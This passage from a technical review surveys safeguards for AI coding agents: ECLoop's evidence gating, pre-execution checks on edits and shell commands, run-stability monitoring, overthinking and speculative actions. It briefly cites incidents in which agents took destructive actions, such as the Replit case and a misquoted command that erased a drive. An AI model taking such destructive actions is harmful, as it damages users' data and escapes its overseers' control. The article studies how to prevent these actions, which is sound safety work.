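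By contrast, when the models reviewed and revised their own patches up to three times, success fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.8 for MiniMax-M2.5. The models did this review after writing the patch and did not have to look at the repository again.

Telling the agent what was missing wasn't enough either. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system and 58 when the software listed the missing evidence but never held an edit. It also solved 58 when a prose summary replaced the itemised list. With only 100 tasks, these differences are uncertain, but they are consistent with the Replit case, where an instruction in a prompt failed to stop the agent.

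### Faults in the benchmark and limits of the design

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The faulty tests affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that fixed every bug properly might score little more than 84%, which is close to ECLoop's best score of 80.6%.

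Faulty tests probably didn't produce the gains, because the tests were the same with and without ECLoop. Memorised solutions are a greater concern. A model that has partly memorised a fix may reproduce it more easily once it has opened the right files, and ECLoop makes it open more of them. Part of the gain could then disappear on code that wasn't in the model's training data. The bug reports in this benchmark are also clearer than most, and a vague report would give the model less to build its list from.

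Even a complete list proves only that the agent opened the files, not that it understood them. The same model writes the list and does the repair, so it may overlook the same thing twice.

The limit of three holds suits a patch, since a wrong one can be rejected before anyone uses it. It would be a poor limit for deleting a storage volume, because the fourth attempt would go through without the evidence. For actions where a mistake would do serious damage, the three-way rule suggests that the software should refuse or ask a person if the evidence is still missing after several holds.

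### Checks on commands and edits

ECLoop tests whether an agent has looked before acting, but an agent may look carefully and still write the action incorrectly, as happened with the misquoted command that erased a C: drive. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies quick checks on the action itself, which run just before a command or edit takes effect and use no language model.

The study distinguishes a clean failure, in which the action doesn't take effect and the agent learns this, from a silent failure, in which the action takes effect in the wrong place without an error message. Suppose an agent decides to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but a line is added near the top of the file before the edit runs. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success, so the agent has no reason to retry, as it could after a clean failure.

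To measure silent failures, Althoubi specified the correct result of each edit before any program applied it. The benchmark had 640 edits, written in several formats, to 224 Python files. The files then changed in ways they might between an agent reading and editing them, such as shifted lines or new indentation.

| How the edit identifies its target | Applied correctly after the file changed | Silently applied in the wrong place |
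|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

When an edit gives only a line number, the software can't check that it has the right line, because the number is valid whatever the line contains. An edit that quotes the text to be replaced fails cleanly if the quotation no longer matches. Naming the function to replace was also risky. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of such edits replaced a different function with the same name.

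Accepting the closest match seems like a good compromise for a single edit, but it made silent errors 39% of the time when an edit had several parts, each with a shorter quotation. Althoubi therefore built a stricter program, Robust-Apply, which rejects very short quotations and any that match in more than one place. It accepts an inexact match only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and at least 0.20 higher than that of the next-best match. In 8,320 trials, it made one silent error.

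However, Robust-Apply also refused many valid edits. On single edits to changed files, it succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 98% for the closest match. It therefore gave up about 47 correct edits in every 100 to prevent about two silent errors, or roughly 20 correct edits per error prevented. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a refusal only makes the agent read the file again, but not if reliable tests would have caught the wrong edits anyway.

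The check on shell commands, which an agent types to run programs, tests whether the command's syntax is valid, whether the program exists on the machine, and whether the program's help text lists the options used. The benchmark contained 1,986 valid commands and four times as many invalid ones. Together, the three tests caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and refused 10.0% of the valid ones, usually in under three milliseconds.

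All the wrong refusals came from the options test, because the software failed to extract some real options from the help text. The syntax and existence tests caught half of the errors and refused no valid command. Althoubi reduced wrong refusals to 7.0% by ignoring one ambiguous kind of option, without missing any more errors. However, the benchmark could not have shown an increase in missed errors, because none of its invalid commands used that kind of option.

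Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in use. Suppose an agent gets 20 commands in 1,000 wrong, with the same mix of errors as the benchmark. The full check would catch about 19 of them and refuse 98 valid commands. The syntax and existence tests alone would catch 10 and refuse no valid ones. It would be sensible, as the study also proposes, to block a command that fails either of those two tests and only warn about suspicious options.

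The errors in both benchmarks were artificial. The study included only 42 commands and 9 edits written by a real model, all of them valid, so it can't show how often agents make these mistakes. The checks also don't test whether an action is wise, so a well-formed command to delete the production database would pass all of them.

### Whether stable behaviour can replace a check

Instead of adding separate checks, a developer might run an agent several times and trust it when the runs agree. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested a version of this idea based on the model's internal states. They had an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B research 100 questions with a search tool, and ran each question ten times with some randomness. They recorded the model's internal state at the fourth step of each run and calculated how similar the states were. They then compared this similarity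 with how much the number of steps varied over the complete runs.

Across the 94 questions with enough data, behaviour was steadier when states were more similar (correlation −0.35). Run length varied about a quarter as much in the quarter of questions with the most similar states as in the quarter with the least similar. The relationship also appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

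Similar states did not indicate a correct answer. Average similarity was 0.903 on 62 questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 on 21 questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. If the agent had acted whenever its runs agreed, it would have acted on a wrong answer in 21 of these 83 cases, or about one in four.

That share is probably too high. The groups seem to be based on a strict test that checked for the expected answer word for word. In a later experiment on 100 questions from the same set, the agent's accuracy was 92% under a more lenient test, so some of the 21 "wrong" answers may have been right but worded differently. With such a small group, the study also can't show that the two kinds of question look identical inside the model.

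The later experiment is better evidence because the researchers changed the agent's stability directly. At the third step, they added either an instruction to commit to one line of reasoning or neutral text of the same length. The instruction made the agent more consistent, with run length varying 28% less than with the neutral text, but not more accurate. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with nothing added.

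Much of the agreement between runs arose because the runs had read the same material. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted steady behaviour better than the internal states did, and once the researchers controlled for that overlap, the states added no measurable predictive power. Ten runs can therefore agree because they all found the same misleading page. On the harder questions, where a warning would be most useful, similarity had almost no relationship with steadiness.

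Stability can still help decide which questions to check. With only three partial runs per question, a monitor comparing a very steady question with a very unsteady one could rank the steadier one higher about 81% of the time. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to gather more evidence, but agreement is a weak reason to skip the check, much as a settled answer in early exit shows only that the model has stopped revising it.

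### Reasoning instead of testing

An agent can also fail by thinking about an action when it should try it. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, examined about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They use "overthinking" in a special sense, for relying on internal reasoning when the agent needs feedback from its environment. They describe three forms:

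- The agent keeps planning and hardly changes or runs anything.
- It issues a chain of actions at once, each assuming that the previous one worked.
- It stops because it predicts that the fix works, or can't work, without running it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for these habits without seeing whether the fix had succeeded. Models with higher scores solved fewer bugs. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. (The paper's introduction calls this nearly three times as high, but it is about 1.6 times.)

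The correlation doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, because a stuck agent may have little left to do but reason. A selection test gives somewhat better evidence that the score is informative. OpenAI's o1 at low effort solved 21.0% of the bugs. When the researchers ran it twice on each bug and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3%. A single attempt per bug at high effort solved 29.1% but cost $1,400 in total, compared with $800 for two attempts per bug at low effort. The $800 apparently excludes the cost of scoring.

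This is evidence against replacing tests with thought, but not against checks. In two of the three forms, the agent commits prematurely by building on a step or declaring the job finished without looking at the result. Running a failing test is both an action and the check the agent needs. ECLoop allows for this by never holding diagnostic commands. A gate that made the agent justify every command in advance could easily encourage the planning that Cuadron and colleagues warn about.

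The study also does not show that agents should simply think less. At low effort, o1 fixed fewer bugs than at high effort and had a slightly higher overthinking score (2.8 against 2.4). When it could call tools through a built-in format instead of writing commands as text, its overthinking score fell to 1.05 and its success rate rose to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement, because it helped much less on another test. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not describe current agents.

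### Acting on a guess and discarding it

Some systems act before the conclusion is ready and still avoid committing to it. Computer processors have long done this through speculative execution, in which the processor guesses which instructions come next, runs them early and throws the work away if the guess was wrong. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, apply the idea to agents:

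1. A slow, capable model starts to work out its decision, or an outside tool starts to process a request.
2. Meanwhile, a fast model guesses what the answer will be.
3. The software starts the next step on the basis of the guess.
4. When the real answer arrives, the software compares the two. If they match, it keeps the work already done. Otherwise it discards that work and continues as usual.

While GPT-5 chose each chess move at high effort, a low-effort copy guessed three likely moves so that the other player could start analysing replies to them. The guesses included the move GPT-5 chose 54.7% of the time, and games took 19.5% less time on average. The high-effort model still chose every move, so the guesses affected only the waiting time.

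There is a limit to what this can save. A correct guess lets two steps run at the same time, so even perfect guesses can only halve the total time when the system looks one step ahead. If guesses are right with probability p and take no time to make, the share of time saved over a long task is:

time saved = p / (1 + p)

For p = 0.547, the predicted saving is 35%. The actual saving was smaller, partly because guessing takes time and easy positions need little analysis. In a simulated shop, the fast model correctly predicted only 22% to 38% of the lookups that a customer's next message would require.

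The method is safe only if a wrong guess leaves nothing behind. Ye and colleagues exclude actions such as deleting records or placing orders unless the software can reverse them. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) is stricter. It starts only actions on a fixed list of read-only types, such as database reads and page visits, and the guess must match the real action in every detail. The main kinds of action differ as follows:

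| Action | How to discard a wrong guess | Whether it is safe to start early |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file or looking up an order | Ignore the result | Yes |
| Editing a separate copy of the code | Delete the copy | Yes |
| Changing a computer setting | Set it again | If a few seconds at the wrong setting do little harm |
| Changing a database after saving a snapshot | Restore the snapshot | If nobody relies on the change in the meantime |
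| Placing an order | Cancel or refund it | Rarely, since the seller may already have acted |
| Sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file | None | No |

Ye and colleagues also tested a case where guesses take effect before the slow model confirms them. Every second, a fast model adjusted a setting that controls how a computer shares its processor between programs, and a slower model overrode it every 10 to 15 seconds. During a 20-second trial, 95% of requests finished within about 38 milliseconds on average with both models, compared with 54 for the slow model alone and 103 with no adjustment. The fast model alone settled on a worse setting than the pair. In this test, a bad guess slowed a few requests until the next adjustment.

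Making an action reversible can therefore partly substitute for a check. In the earlier example, a wrong action incurs a loss of 1,000, and the best choice is to abstain at a loss of 5. Suppose that saving a snapshot incurs a loss of 1 and restoring it incurs a loss of 10. Acting then has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, so the agent should save the snapshot and act, even though it has learned nothing new about the premise.

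That calculation assumes that somebody notices the mistake before the snapshot expires or people start to rely on the wrong data. Althoubi points out that a silent failure never triggers a rollback, because no error appears. If the owner caught only half of the mistakes in time, the expected loss from acting would rise to about 51, and the agent should abstain again. With these numbers, the owner would have to catch at least 97% of the mistakes in time for the snapshot to justify acting.
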